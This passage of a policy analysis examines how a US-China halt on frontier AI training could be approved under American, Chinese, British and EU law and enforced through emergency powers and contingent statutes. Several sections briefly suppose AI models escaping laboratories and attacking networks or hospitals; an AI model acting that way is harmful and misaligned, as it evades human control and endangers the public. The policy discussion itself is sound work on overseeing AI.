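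China's public position is almost the reverse. Xi wants AI to remain under human control, and his government favours a central role for the UN. In July he told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", The Daily Jagran reported. He also promoted open-source AI and offered to help developing countries build their own capabilities. A pact that froze two countries' lead would be awkward to reconcile with that message. In 1968 China denounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a fraud by the two superpowers.

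None of this means that China supports a halt. Researchers at Fudan University, who do not speak for the government, argue that no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities and that several generations of models would appear before negotiators finished. They warn that states could use calls for a pause against their rivals. They also think no agreement could cover the thousands of start-ups, university laboratories and open-source groups that work on AI. This objection is weaker for a halt limited to the largest training runs, which few of those groups could afford.

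The chip restrictions of 16 November gave Beijing another reason for suspicion. Besides limiting remote access, the US Commerce Department required licences to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, citing a high risk that the chips would be diverted to China, as Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports.

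The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures while calling for talks. The ministry said the rules ran counter to understandings between the two leaders. The Business Times describes one such tacit understanding, under which the United States would hold off on new technology restrictions and China would keep supplying critical minerals. American officials had already complained that too few Chinese rare earth magnets were arriving. Each government could therefore accuse the other of breaking an unwritten bargain.

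The rules came eleven days before the next AI dialogue, scheduled for 27 November according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Ng reports that the wider trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. A written halt agreement with inspections would depend less on goodwill than the tacit bargain did, but the two governments still have to trust each other enough to negotiate one.

The restrictions may also weaken the chip controls that a long halt would rely on. The Business Times reported that shares in China's largest chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International, rose as much as 9 percent the next day because investors expected more demand for Chinese chips. If China learns to make advanced chips without foreign equipment, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan will have less power to enforce a halt there, and China's consent will matter more.

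## Treaty approval at home and advance authorization

Trump and Xi could sign a halt agreement that immediately binds both countries under international law, but domestic law may require someone else to approve it first. In the United States, the agreement could need approval from two-thirds of the Senate, from majorities in both houses of Congress, or from neither, depending on the legal form the president chooses. Congress could give its approval years before a crisis.

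### Three American routes

International lawyers call any binding agreement between states a treaty. American lawyers use the word only for agreements that go to the Senate and call the rest executive agreements. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023) cites estimates that more than 90 percent of U.S. international agreements are executive agreements.

| Route | Votes needed | Legal limit |
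|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | It cannot override the Constitution, and many of its duties need a further law before courts will enforce them |
| Agreement approved by both houses | A majority in each house and the president's signature | Lawyers dispute whether it can replace a treaty on every major subject |
| Agreement made by the president alone | None | It must rest on the president's own constitutional powers, which are weakest when Congress objects |

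If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block a treaty. An ordinary bill needs only a majority, but 41 senators can usually prevent a vote on it by refusing to end debate. Approving an agreement through an ordinary bill is therefore only slightly easier in the Senate, and it also requires a vote in the House. It becomes much easier if Congress has already promised to hold a vote.

The courts have not settled which agreements must go to the Senate as treaties. Some scholars, including John Yoo, argue that arms control agreements must. The Justice Department's *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations* (1996) concluded that Congress can authorise an arms control agreement by statute, even one that substantially changes an existing treaty. Senators have often resisted this view. In 1976 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held hearings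 on a resolution stating that significant political, military or economic commitments should be treaties. In 1994 Congress passed a law that no agreement substantively changing the 1972 treaty on missile defences would bind the United States unless the president made it as a treaty, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Clinton is Bypassing the Senate on the ABM Treaty*.

A president who wants a halt within days would be tempted to make an agreement without Congress. The Supreme Court has upheld such agreements mainly when they settled financial claims with other countries. For harder cases, courts often use a framework that Justice Robert Jackson set out in 1952, when the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest with Congress's authorization, uncertain when Congress is silent, and at its "lowest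 ebb" against Congress's will.

The Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Scope of the President's Article II Foreign Policy Authorities* notes that the Supreme Court has sometimes treated congressional silence as acquiescence, which can help a president. Proposing a halt bill is therefore risky for supporters of a standby agreement. In the steel case, several justices noted that Congress had earlier considered giving presidents a power of seizure and decided not to. If Congress debated a halt bill and rejected it, a president who later halted AI development alone would be in a weaker legal position than if nobody had proposed the bill.

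A president can also make an agreement under a treaty that the Senate has already approved. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld an agreement with Japan on the trial of American soldiers in the 1950s partly because the Senate had known of the planned agreement when it approved the underlying security treaty. Similarly, a halt protocol to an AI framework convention might not need a separate Senate vote if senators saw the draft protocol when they voted on the convention, and the convention clearly authorised the president to accept it.

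### Agreements that Congress learns about afterwards

A non-binding pledge needs no approval. Bunn's *Duma Senate Logjam* describes how NATO and Russia called their 1997 charter a "political" agreement so that neither the Senate nor the Russian parliament might have to vote on it. The United States could lawfully join a halt made by parallel announcements in the same way, although the president would still need legal power to stop companies.

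The Case Act, as amended in 2022, requires the Secretary of State to send congressional leaders the texts of international agreements every month, including important non-binding ones, and to explain their legal basis. Each report covers the previous month, so Congress might not receive the text of a thirty-day halt until after the halt had ended. The State Department has 120 days after an agreement takes effect to publish this information.

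The act also has gaps. Officials must write down binding oral agreements, but the Congressional Research Service finds it unclear whether they must do the same for non-binding ones. Non-binding instruments made under the Defense Department's authority are exempt. Because of either gap, Congress might never receive a report of the unwritten understanding on military AI that Bessent described in November.

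### Whether AI training counts as an armament

Congress has restricted how the United States can enter arms control agreements. Under 22 U.S.C. § 2573(b), officials cannot rely on existing legislation to commit the country to militarily significant limits on its "Armed Forces or armaments"; they need a treaty or further legislation. Congress passed the original version in 1961 and added the words about military significance in 1994.

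No court has decided whether section 2573(b) covers AI training. On a narrow reading, a commercial model is not an armament, even if soldiers sometimes use it. Section 2576, on information for arms control officials, supports this reading because it mentions "technology with potential military application" separately from armaments. Congress evidently knew how to refer to such technology, but did not do so in section 2573(b).

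The broader reading is more persuasive if the halt includes military projects, as Scholefield and colleagues would prefer. An agreement that stopped the Defense Department from training a model to control drones or attack enemy networks would limit something much closer to a weapon than a civilian model is. The length of the halt also matters, because a thirty-day pause would hardly change the military balance but a ten-year halt might.

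A 1994 change to the ban's wording gives presidents another argument for acting alone. The ban used to cover actions under "any other law", and it now refers to "any other Act". The Constitution is a law but not an act of Congress, so a president could claim that an agreement based only on constitutional powers falls outside the ban. This reading would leave the section with little effect, and many members of Congress would reject it.

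Courts often avoid such disputes, so Congress would probably have to defend its own position, for example by withholding money. The Heritage Foundation's *The Senate Should Block the White House's End Run on the ABM Treaty* describes a 1996 law that barred spending on a missile defence agreement unless the agreement met certain conditions, such as approval by Congress. Drafters could reduce the legal risk by leaving military projects out of a halt, but Beijing would then suspect that the Pentagon was continuing the work. A statute that approves the halt and settles the question would be safer.

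### Three votes on arms control

Congress used this method for the SALT I Interim Agreement, which Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed on 26 May 1972. It froze the two countries' long-range missile launchers for five years while they negotiated a fuller treaty. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) calls the agreement a "holding action". The treaty limiting missile defences, signed the same day, had no end date.

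Secretary of State William Rogers recommended sending the missile defence treaty to the Senate and the Interim Agreement to both houses of Congress. His letter, published by the State Department (1972), describes the Interim Agreement as "limited in scope and time". A president could describe a ninety-day halt to AI training in the same way.

The House approved the agreement by 330 votes to 7 on 18 August (Voteview, *92nd Congress > House > Vote 566*). The Senate first adopted an amendment by Henry Jackson, by 56 votes to 35 (Voteview, *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*). Jackson objected that the freeze left the Soviet Union with more missiles, and his amendment asked the president to seek equal numbers in any future treaty. The Senate then approved the agreement by 88 to 2 on 14 September (Voteview). Nixon signed the approving resolution on 30 September, and the agreement entered into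 force on 3 October, 130 days after it was signed in Moscow.

According to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, the freeze on new land-based launchers started on 1 July, three months before the agreement became binding. Rogers explained that both governments had agreed to do nothing the texts would prohibit while they waited for approval, unless one gave notice that it would not go ahead. The United States and China could use a similar understanding to start a halt before Congress voted.

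The Senate approved the missile defence treaty on 3 August, well before Congress approved the Interim Agreement. Approval by both houses was therefore no faster than approval as a treaty, probably because the House had to vote twice and senators objected more to the Interim Agreement's freeze.

President Clinton had much less success with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He sent it to the Senate in September 1997, and the chairman of the foreign relations committee, Jesse Helms, refused to hold hearings on it for two years. Democrats kept demanding a vote, but a quick vote helps a treaty's supporters only if they have already persuaded enough senators. The Republican leader, Trent Lott, offered one at less than two weeks' notice, when he knew that the treaty would lose. Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking to postpone the vote, but a few Republicans insisted on holding it.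 The treaty lost by 48 votes to 51 on 13 October 1999. Many opponents doubted that inspectors could detect small tests or that American weapons would stay reliable without testing.

President Obama signed the New START treaty on 8 April 2010, and the Senate approved it on 22 December by 71 to 26. To win Republican votes, his administration promised to spend more than $85 billion over ten years on modernising the nuclear weapons complex. Senators asked to approve an AI halt might likewise demand more money for military AI or tighter chip controls on China, which could make the agreement harder for Beijing to accept.

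The two-thirds rule did not decide the Senate result in any of these cases. The test ban fell short of even a simple majority, and the other two agreements had more than two-thirds. The choice of legal route could be decisive in a more closely divided Senate, and AI may well divide it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose limits in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* and stress that AI could greatly increase a state's power. Senators who agree with them would probably vote against a halt in any legal form.

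### Authorising an agreement in advance

Congress has often authorised agreements before presidents made them. In 1792 it let the Postmaster General arrange to exchange mail with other countries, and in 2018 it authorised agreements on sharing electronic evidence. Trade and civil nuclear power offer more detailed models.

Under trade promotion authority, Congress lists the objectives that trade negotiators must pursue. In return, it promises to vote on the finished agreement by a deadline, without amending it, and to limit debate so that a minority of senators cannot block it. The version passed in 2015 required the president to notify Congress 90 days before starting talks and 90 days before signing, and to publish the text 60 days before signing. Congress then had up to 90 days in session to vote on the bill carrying out the agreement. It passed the bill for the trade agreement with Mexico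 and Canada only 34 days after the bill was introduced in December 2019.

Either house of Congress can undo the promise of a timely vote on a trade agreement by changing its own rules. In April 2008, President George W. Bush sent Congress a trade agreement with Colombia against the wishes of the House leadership. The House voted to suspend its deadline, and Congress did not approve the agreement until October 2011. The trade authority granted in 2015 lapsed in July 2021.

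The model for nuclear power is section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, which governs agreements to export reactors and fuel. The law sets nine conditions, including that the other country promise not to use American material for weapons and accept American control over whether it reprocesses the fuel. If an agreement meets all nine, it can take effect after 90 days of continuous congressional session unless Congress passes a law blocking it. If the president waives a condition, Congress has to vote to approve the agreement.

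The United States has such an agreement with China. President Obama sent the current version to Congress in April 2015, and it took effect that October without Congress voting to approve it. Congress can evidently let a president make an agreement with China on sensitive technology, provided Congress has set the main terms beforehand.

Trade promotion authority and Section 123 both involve months of waiting, so neither would work unchanged in an emergency, but a halt statute could combine them. Trade promotion authority suits approving a standby agreement in calm times, when Congress can study a finished text. Section 123 is closer to what a president would need to activate the agreement, if Congress removed the waiting period and limited the duration instead.

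| Clause | Possible contents | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted terms | An agreement that follows a draft attached to the statute, covers only training above a stated amount of compute, and places the same duties on both countries | The nine conditions in section 123 |
| Maximum duration | Ninety days, with no second halt within a year unless Congress approves it | The five-year limit in SALT I |
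| Reporting | The text and the evidence of danger to congressional leaders within 48 hours, then a report every two weeks | The Case Act, with shorter deadlines |
| Expiry | The president's authority ends after four years unless Congress renews it | Trade promotion authority |
| Vote to continue | A vote in both houses by day 75, without amendments; if either rejects it, the halt ends on day 90 | Trade promotion authority |

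The agreement itself should contain the same ninety-day limit. Otherwise the agreement could still require the United States to continue a halt with China after the president's authority to do so had expired. The statute should also state that it is the further legislation that section 2573(b) requires. The Justice Department saw no difference between authorising an agreement and "pre"-authorising it, since authority must always come before the legally effective act.

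The default in the last row determines how much control Congress keeps. Giroti (2025), in *Made in the U.S.A*, describes how congressional oversight of arms exports has eroded since the 1980s. The president can generally approve a sale unless Congress passes a law to stop it, and can veto that law. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so 34 senators are enough to protect the president's decision. If a halt also continued unless Congress passed a law to end it, a president could prolong it for years with the support of about a third of one house. Requiring a vote to continue the halt prevents that, but an opposition party could then end it by withholding its votes, even while the danger remained.

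### Binding a later Congress

A common and correct objection is that one Congress cannot bind the next, a principle the Justice Department's opinion also relies on. A later Congress could repeal the halt statute at any time. If it did so before the president used the statute, the United States would break no promise, but China would lose part of what it thought it had.

Repeal during a halt is different because, according to the American Society of International Law's *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, Congress can override an agreement at home, but doing so puts the country in breach of its duty to the other party. Congress would also have to pass the repeal over a likely veto in less than ninety days. The objection is therefore much stronger against a ten-year halt, during which control of Congress could change five times.

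Presidents can be less reliable than Congress in keeping to treaties. In 2002 George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty after six months' notice, without asking Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) describes a 2023 law in which Congress tried to prevent something similar by forbidding a president from leaving NATO without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress. It is doubtful whether such a law would hold. In a 2020 opinion on another treaty, the Justice Department claimed that the power to withdraw belongs to the president alone.

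The other objection is that Congress should not approve a text it has not seen. The Supreme Court has long allowed Congress to delegate decisions if the statute gives the executive a clear enough principle to follow. In 1892 and 1928, the Court rejected challenges to laws that let presidents adjust tariffs. A statute that authorised "any agreement necessary for AI safety" would be much easier to attack, legally and politically, than one that listed the permitted terms.

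Attaching the draft agreement largely answers the objection, because Congress would have read the text and would be leaving only its activation to the president. But the United States and China would first have to agree on the draft. If Congress legislated before then, it could set only the outer limits of an agreement, and China would learn how much the American negotiators were allowed to concede. Trade negotiators face the same problem, though some have used such limits as leverage by telling the other side that Congress would accept nothing more.

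### China

Under China's 1990 law on concluding treaties, the State Council, China's cabinet, negotiates treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements, and the president then ratifies those it approves.

Chinese law requires the Standing Committee to approve political treaties, agreements that conflict with other Chinese laws, and agreements whose text calls for ratification. Many other agreements need only the State Council's approval. A halt agreement between two great powers looks like a political treaty, though Beijing might classify a ninety-day one as a lesser agreement. The drafters could remove one reason for Standing Committee approval by leaving out a ratification clause.

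The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress has roughly 170 members and normally meets every two months, but it can meet sooner. In July 2023 it removed the foreign minister, Qin Gang, at a session its leaders had called the day before. Its vote on a halt would rarely be in doubt, because the Communist Party's leadership would already have decided. Reaching that decision among the ministries and the military would take longer than the vote, and outsiders cannot observe that process.

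China and the United States both joined the Paris climate agreement in September 2016. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress voted to ratify it, while Obama joined through an executive agreement without asking the Senate. Less than a year later, his successor announced that the United States would leave. Chinese officials may therefore ask for a vote in Congress before they rely on an American promise to halt frontier AI development for longer than a few months.

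### Britain and the European Union

Britain's government makes treaties, but an act of 2010 gives Parliament a chance to object. Ministers must put a treaty that needs ratification before Parliament for 21 sitting days, usually about five weeks. If the House of Commons votes against it, ministers who still want to ratify it must explain why and wait another 21 sitting days. The Commons can keep voting against the treaty and delay ratification indefinitely. The House of Lords can object but cannot block ratification.

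A minister can skip the waiting period in exceptional cases, provided neither house has already voted against the treaty. The minister must then give Parliament the text and the reasons. The government used this exception in July 2022 to approve Finland's and Sweden's entry into NATO within days of signing. The waiting period applies only to ratification and similar formal steps, so it does not delay a treaty that binds Britain on signature.

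The European Union approves treaties under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The Council, made up of national ministers, authorises negotiations, signature and finally the Union's consent to be bound. For many subjects, it needs the European Parliament's approval before that last step. In urgent cases, the two can agree on a deadline for the Parliament's vote.

When the Council authorises signature, it can also decide that the Union will apply the agreement provisionally. The Union began provisionally applying its trade agreement with Britain eight days after negotiators finished it, and the Parliament did not vote on it until April 2021. Members of the Parliament disliked being asked to approve an agreement already in operation, but rejecting it would have disrupted trade.

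National security remains the responsibility of each EU member state, so if a halt agreement covered military AI, all 27 states would probably have to join it separately under their own constitutions. The EU's trade agreement with Canada also needs national approvals, and the EU has applied most of it provisionally since September 2017 while waiting for them. A first halt could avoid this problem by covering only commercial training.

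### Shortest lawful times

The times below are counted from signature, or from the finished text if approval comes before signature. They assume that leaders want the halt and that nobody uses procedural rules to delay it. The precedents show how long approval took when governments had a reason to hurry, or at least broad support.

| Route | Shortest lawful time | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| US president alone | The same day | The 1963 hotline agreement took effect on signature |
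| US agreement under a halt statute already passed | The same day | None for arms control |
| US agreement approved by both houses | One day | Congress declared war on Japan within a day of the attack on Pearl Harbor; SALT I took 130 days |
| US treaty approved by the Senate | About a day, if no senator objects | 29 days for Finland's and Sweden's entry into NATO in 2022; 258 days for New START |
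| US agreement under section 123 | 90 days in session, unless Congress acts sooner | About six months for the 2015 agreement with China |
| China, State Council approval | The same day | Outsiders rarely see the dates |
| China, Standing Committee approval | About two days, with a special session | More than four months for the Paris Agreement |
| Britain, ordinary procedure | 21 sitting days, or about five weeks | Most treaties that need ratification |
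| Britain, exceptional procedure | The same day | A few days for Finland's and Sweden's entry into NATO |
| European Union, provisional application | A day or two after the Council agrees | Eight days for the 2020 trade agreement with Britain |
| European Union, full approval | Several days, with an urgent vote in the Parliament | Five days for the Paris Agreement in 2016, counted from the ministers' decision to speed up ratification |

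## Emergency powers and contingent statutes

A halt agreement binds governments, not companies, so American officials would also need a domestic law that lets them both order a laboratory to stop and punish it for refusing. If that law is weak, a judge may suspend the order, and China would see American training resume days after the United States promised to stop.

The table shows what the main laws plainly allow and how they would have to be read to authorize a halt. Where that reading is too broad, a halt would require a new law.

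| Law | What it plainly allows | What a halt would need it to mean |
|---|---|---|
| US International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Blocking dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest | An American company's training run involves such property, and the threat comes from abroad |
| US Defense Production Act | Giving defence orders priority and directing scarce supplies | Clearing training runs out of data centres promotes national defence |
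| US Communications Act, section 706 | Closing radio stations in an emergency, and wire facilities in war or under threat of war | A data centre is a communications facility |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Restricting or recalling a model on the EU market | The Commission can also stop the training of a model that is not yet on the market |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Almost anything an act of Parliament could do, for 30 days | The danger is serious and close enough to count as an emergency |
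| China's Emergency Response Law | Closing sites and suspending business that could make an incident worse | An AI accident is one of the emergencies the law covers |

### American emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the basis of most American sanctions. To use it, the president must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president may then "prevent or prohibit" the use of property in which a foreign country or national has any interest. President Carter was the first to use the act, freezing Iranian assets in 1979.

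In 2025 Trump became the first president to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to impose tariffs. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the act does not authorise them. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. Three justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which a president needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political significance. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough.

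The ruling does not directly exclude a halt, because a halt is not a tax and the act contains the word "prohibit". But no president has used the act to shut down a domestic industry, and judges who wanted clear authority for tariffs would probably want it for a shutdown too. The requirement for a foreign element is a bigger obstacle. Foreign investors own shares in leading American developers, but shareholders do not own a company's computers, and a model that escapes from a laboratory in California is a domestic threat. The act would apply more easily to an order about chips that a Chinese company rents in Virginia. The act also protects the exchange of "informational materials", which was one reason federal judges blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok in 2020. A developer might claim the same protection for its models.

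The Defense Production Act of 1950 is a better fit. It lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary to promote national defence, which includes protecting critical infrastructure. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, an allocation directive can order a firm to stop producing something or to divert supplies to another purpose. Presidents have mostly used the act to obtain more of something, such as ventilators in 2020, although that April the government also used it to restrict mask exports. Biden's 2023 order used the act to make developers report large training runs, so a future president could probably demand such reports again.

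The best precedent for closing an industry comes from a wartime law with similar wording. In October 1942, the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close to free their workers and machinery for mines producing metals needed for the war. The order lasted until mid-1945. The owners demanded compensation, but the Supreme Court held in 1958 that the government owed them nothing.

A US president could arguably use the Defense Production Act to order data centres to stop training and use their chips to hunt for escaped AI agents. An order to leave the chips idle would be harder to defend, because it would not allocate anything to defence. The act also allows control of the general civilian market only for materials that are scarce and essential to defence. Most of its powers are temporary, so a halt plan based on them would depend on Congress renewing them in time.

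Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 would be of limited use in halting AI development. After Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt used it to take control of radio and wire facilities. The president can still close radio stations in a national emergency, but closing wire facilities requires a state or threat of war. Cutting a data centre's connections might contain agents that were attacking other networks, but a training run inside one building could continue offline.

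AI Futures Project argues that the US government could make companies pace frontier development today with almost no preparation. That may be true in practice, since an order to use all compute for serving customers would be easy to state and for auditors to check. But none of these statutes clearly supports such an order, and a judge might suspend the order within days if a company sued. Since a 2025 Supreme Court ruling, federal judges can generally protect only the parties that sue, so one laboratory might win permission to continue while its rivals remained stopped.

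### Europe, Britain and China

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission has had this power since August 2026 and can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover for refusing. But Article 2 excludes research, testing and development from the Act before a model reaches the market. The Commission might argue that a provider already selling a model must reduce the risks of training it further, because Article 55 covers risks from development. It could hardly make that argument about a new, unreleased model.

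The EU has a faster route in Article 122 of its main treaty, which lets national ministers adopt economic emergency measures without the European Parliament's approval. In October 2022 they used it to require cuts of at least 5 percent in electricity use at peak hours. Using it to halt AI training would require an even broader reading of the article, because the aim would be safety rather than supply.

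Britain has the broadest emergency power of the three. Under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the government can make regulations with the force of an act of Parliament if an emergency has happened or is about to happen, the need is urgent and existing law may not be enough. The emergency must threaten serious damage, for instance through loss of life or disruption of communications. The regulations can prohibit specified activities and confiscate property, with or without compensation. They lapse after 30 days, or seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both houses have approved them by then.

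An escaped model that was disrupting hospitals would probably meet this test, but a worrying evaluation result might not. Ministers have never used Part 2, and Parliament passed a separate act even for Covid-19. The heaviest penalty the regulations can create is three months in prison, which might not deter a company that expected to win an AI race, though officials could also seize its equipment.

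The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the British government introduced in November 2025, would add a narrower power. As introduced, it would bring large data centres under cybersecurity regulation and let ministers give operators binding directions to protect national security. Ministers could issue a direction to the operator of a data centre whose systems were under attack or attacking others. The bill does not mention stopping AI training, so halting work that had not yet caused a security problem would again require interpreting the bill broadly.

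Like the EU's rules, China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, let regulators suspend a service but do not apply to organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in China. The general emergency laws go further. The Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, lets governments close sites, restrict the use of equipment and suspend business activities that could make an incident worse. The Cybersecurity Law allows temporary limits on network communications in a particular area if the State Council approves. In 2025 the government added AI safety to its national emergency plan.

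A Chinese company would find it hard to challenge a halt in court, because the Administrative Litigation Law bars lawsuits over acts of state in defence and foreign affairs. American negotiators therefore have little reason to worry about whether Beijing can stop its companies, and more reason to worry about whether it would stop a secret state project.

### Laws that wait for a condition

A contingent statute is a law that a legislature passes in advance and whose duties or powers take effect when a stated condition is met. It would let Congress debate a halt calmly and leave the executive to determine when the condition had been met.

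The Supreme Court upheld a contingent statute in *Field v. Clark* (1892). The Tariff Act of 1890 let sugar, coffee, tea and hides into the United States free of duty. It required the president to suspend the exemption for any country whose duties on American goods he found "unequal and unreasonable". Importers argued that Congress had given away its power to make laws. The Court disagreed because Congress had already fixed the duties that would apply, and the president only had to determine that the condition was met.

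*J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928) allowed Congress to delegate more. A 1922 law let the president change a duty by up to 50 percent to offset differences between American and foreign production costs. President Coolidge had used this power to raise the duty on barium dioxide from four to six cents a pound. Congress had not set the new rate itself, but the Court upheld the law because it gave the president an "intelligible principle" to follow.

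Opponents of a halt statute could still invoke the nondelegation doctrine, which forbids Congress to hand over its lawmaking power. The Court struck down two delegations in 1935 and none since, and in June 2025 it confirmed the lenient test by six votes to three. Some justices want a stricter test, but even Justice Neil Gorsuch, in a 2019 dissent that called for tighter limits, accepted that Congress may make a rule depend on facts the executive finds. A statute that lists the banned activities and takes effect only after a factual finding would therefore be safer than one that lets the president stop any AI work he considers dangerous. Explicit wording would also satisfy the major questions doctrine, which counted against the tariffs because the 1977 act never mentioned them.

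### Drafting a halt statute

The wording below is a sketch of an American law that would order companies to stop once a halt agreement with China became active.

| Element | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Finding | The duties begin when the Secretary of Commerce certifies that the halt agreement is active and that China has ordered its developers to stop. |
| Scope | No one may start or continue a training run above the limit in the schedule, or use a model to automate AI research. Developers may keep serving outside customers with existing models. |
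| Enforcement | Developers must save their work and stop within 12 hours of notice. The Secretary may order electricity suppliers to disconnect a site that continues. |
| Duration | The duties end after 30 days, or after 90 if the Secretary certifies a second trigger. |
| Court review | Only the federal appeals court in Washington may hear a challenge. It must rule within 14 days, and the halt continues until then. |
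| Compensation | The government pays for equipment it seizes or damages, but not for profits lost during the first 90 days. |
| Renewal | Both houses must vote by day 75 on whether to extend the duties. Only a new law can extend them beyond day 90. |

To make the finding, the Secretary has to certify two events but does not have to judge how dangerous AI is, which makes the law similar to the one upheld in *Field v. Clark*. The law would not guarantee that the government acts. In April 2024 Congress passed a law banning TikTok from American app stores unless its Chinese owner sold it by 19 January 2025. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline, but Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it and extended the delay several times. China would remember that case when deciding how far to rely on an American statute.

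The scope should leave officials little room to favour one company. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complained after Amodei's November essay that nobody had explained how to control the officials who would hold a kill switch. A rule based on compute would partly address this concern because, as AI Futures Project points out, it applies to all frontier companies equally, whereas officials could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company they disliked. A compute rule still has gaps, since companies with warning of a halt could generate large amounts of training data beforehand and use it when the halt ended.

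The TikTok law also sent every challenge to the appeals court in Washington, which took seven months to rule. Fourteen days is much less time, but the judges would have only two certificates and a list of sites to consider. They might object to a complete ban on interim relief, so the statute should let them release a company that the order plainly does not cover.

The government would probably not have to pay AI developers for lost profits. The gold mine case supports this, and the Supreme Court also held in 2002 that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking of the owners' land. Congress might still choose to pay smaller AI developers, both for fairness and to give them less reason to sue.

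Congress could keep control of a halt by giving it an expiry date. The halt would end by itself, and extending it would take an ordinary bill that the president could sign or veto. This avoids the problem with a legislative veto, in which one or both houses cancel an executive decision without sending a bill to the president. The Supreme Court ruled the legislative veto unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

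### The proposals of 2026

Amodei has widened the power he wants the American government to have. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed letting the government block the deployment of a model that outside testers found too dangerous. The power would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. He also wanted safeguards against political favouritism. The government could not have used this version of the power to stop training.

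In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress became public. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a much higher bar, under which the government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The draft would be nearly useless for a halt because a half-trained model could rarely be shown to pose an imminent risk.

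The November outline comes closer. It would let the government block internal training as well as release, "subject to a defined administrative process", according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an otherwise hostile commentary. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that officials could use this power when a model's capabilities passed certain limits without matching progress in safeguards. States could pass stricter rules, and companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed the federal rules. If the limits applied to every developer, the result could resemble a domestic halt, though Amodei rejects a general halt. In an emergency, the administrative process would have to take hours or days, because a two-month process would outlast a thirty-day halt.

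Amodei's proposed wait before a new model helps build its successor would only slow development. If each generation had to wait 90 days before working on the next, there could be at most about four generations a year, however fast the models worked. A 60-day wait would allow six. Anthropic's trial, which InfoCom puts at 14 days, would allow 26. AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier, which would allow four generations in three years. These figures support Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who called Amodei's waiting periods "too fast", according to Common Dreams.

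Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agrees with much of the outline but doubts that Anthropic will fight for it. He wrote on social media that the October draft was the only federal bill the company had supported. Alek Westover and Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to deciding case by case. They argue that regulators cannot reliably judge how dangerous a model will become, so they could end up approving risky work. A general halt avoids this problem but also stops harmless projects.

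The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would stop far more. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. S. 2938, a bill in the U.S. Congress on AI testing, sets a higher threshold of 10²⁶.

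The sponsors' descriptions of the ban differ. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, includes any system that could match human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some existing models might already qualify. Their press release, republished by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover systems able to disempower humanity. A developer could not easily tell whether its model met any of these tests, and a wrong guess could bring up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

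The bill works like a contingent statute in reverse, because the halt starts at once and ends when a condition is met. An earlier Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), has the same structure, and its moratorium would last until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. Under the September bill, a president could end the halt early by having the new department issue weak rules quickly, or prolong it for years by leaving the rules unfinished. A standby law could borrow that bill's compute threshold and penalties but delay the duties until a halt agreement became active. The sponsors might accept that addition, since their bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

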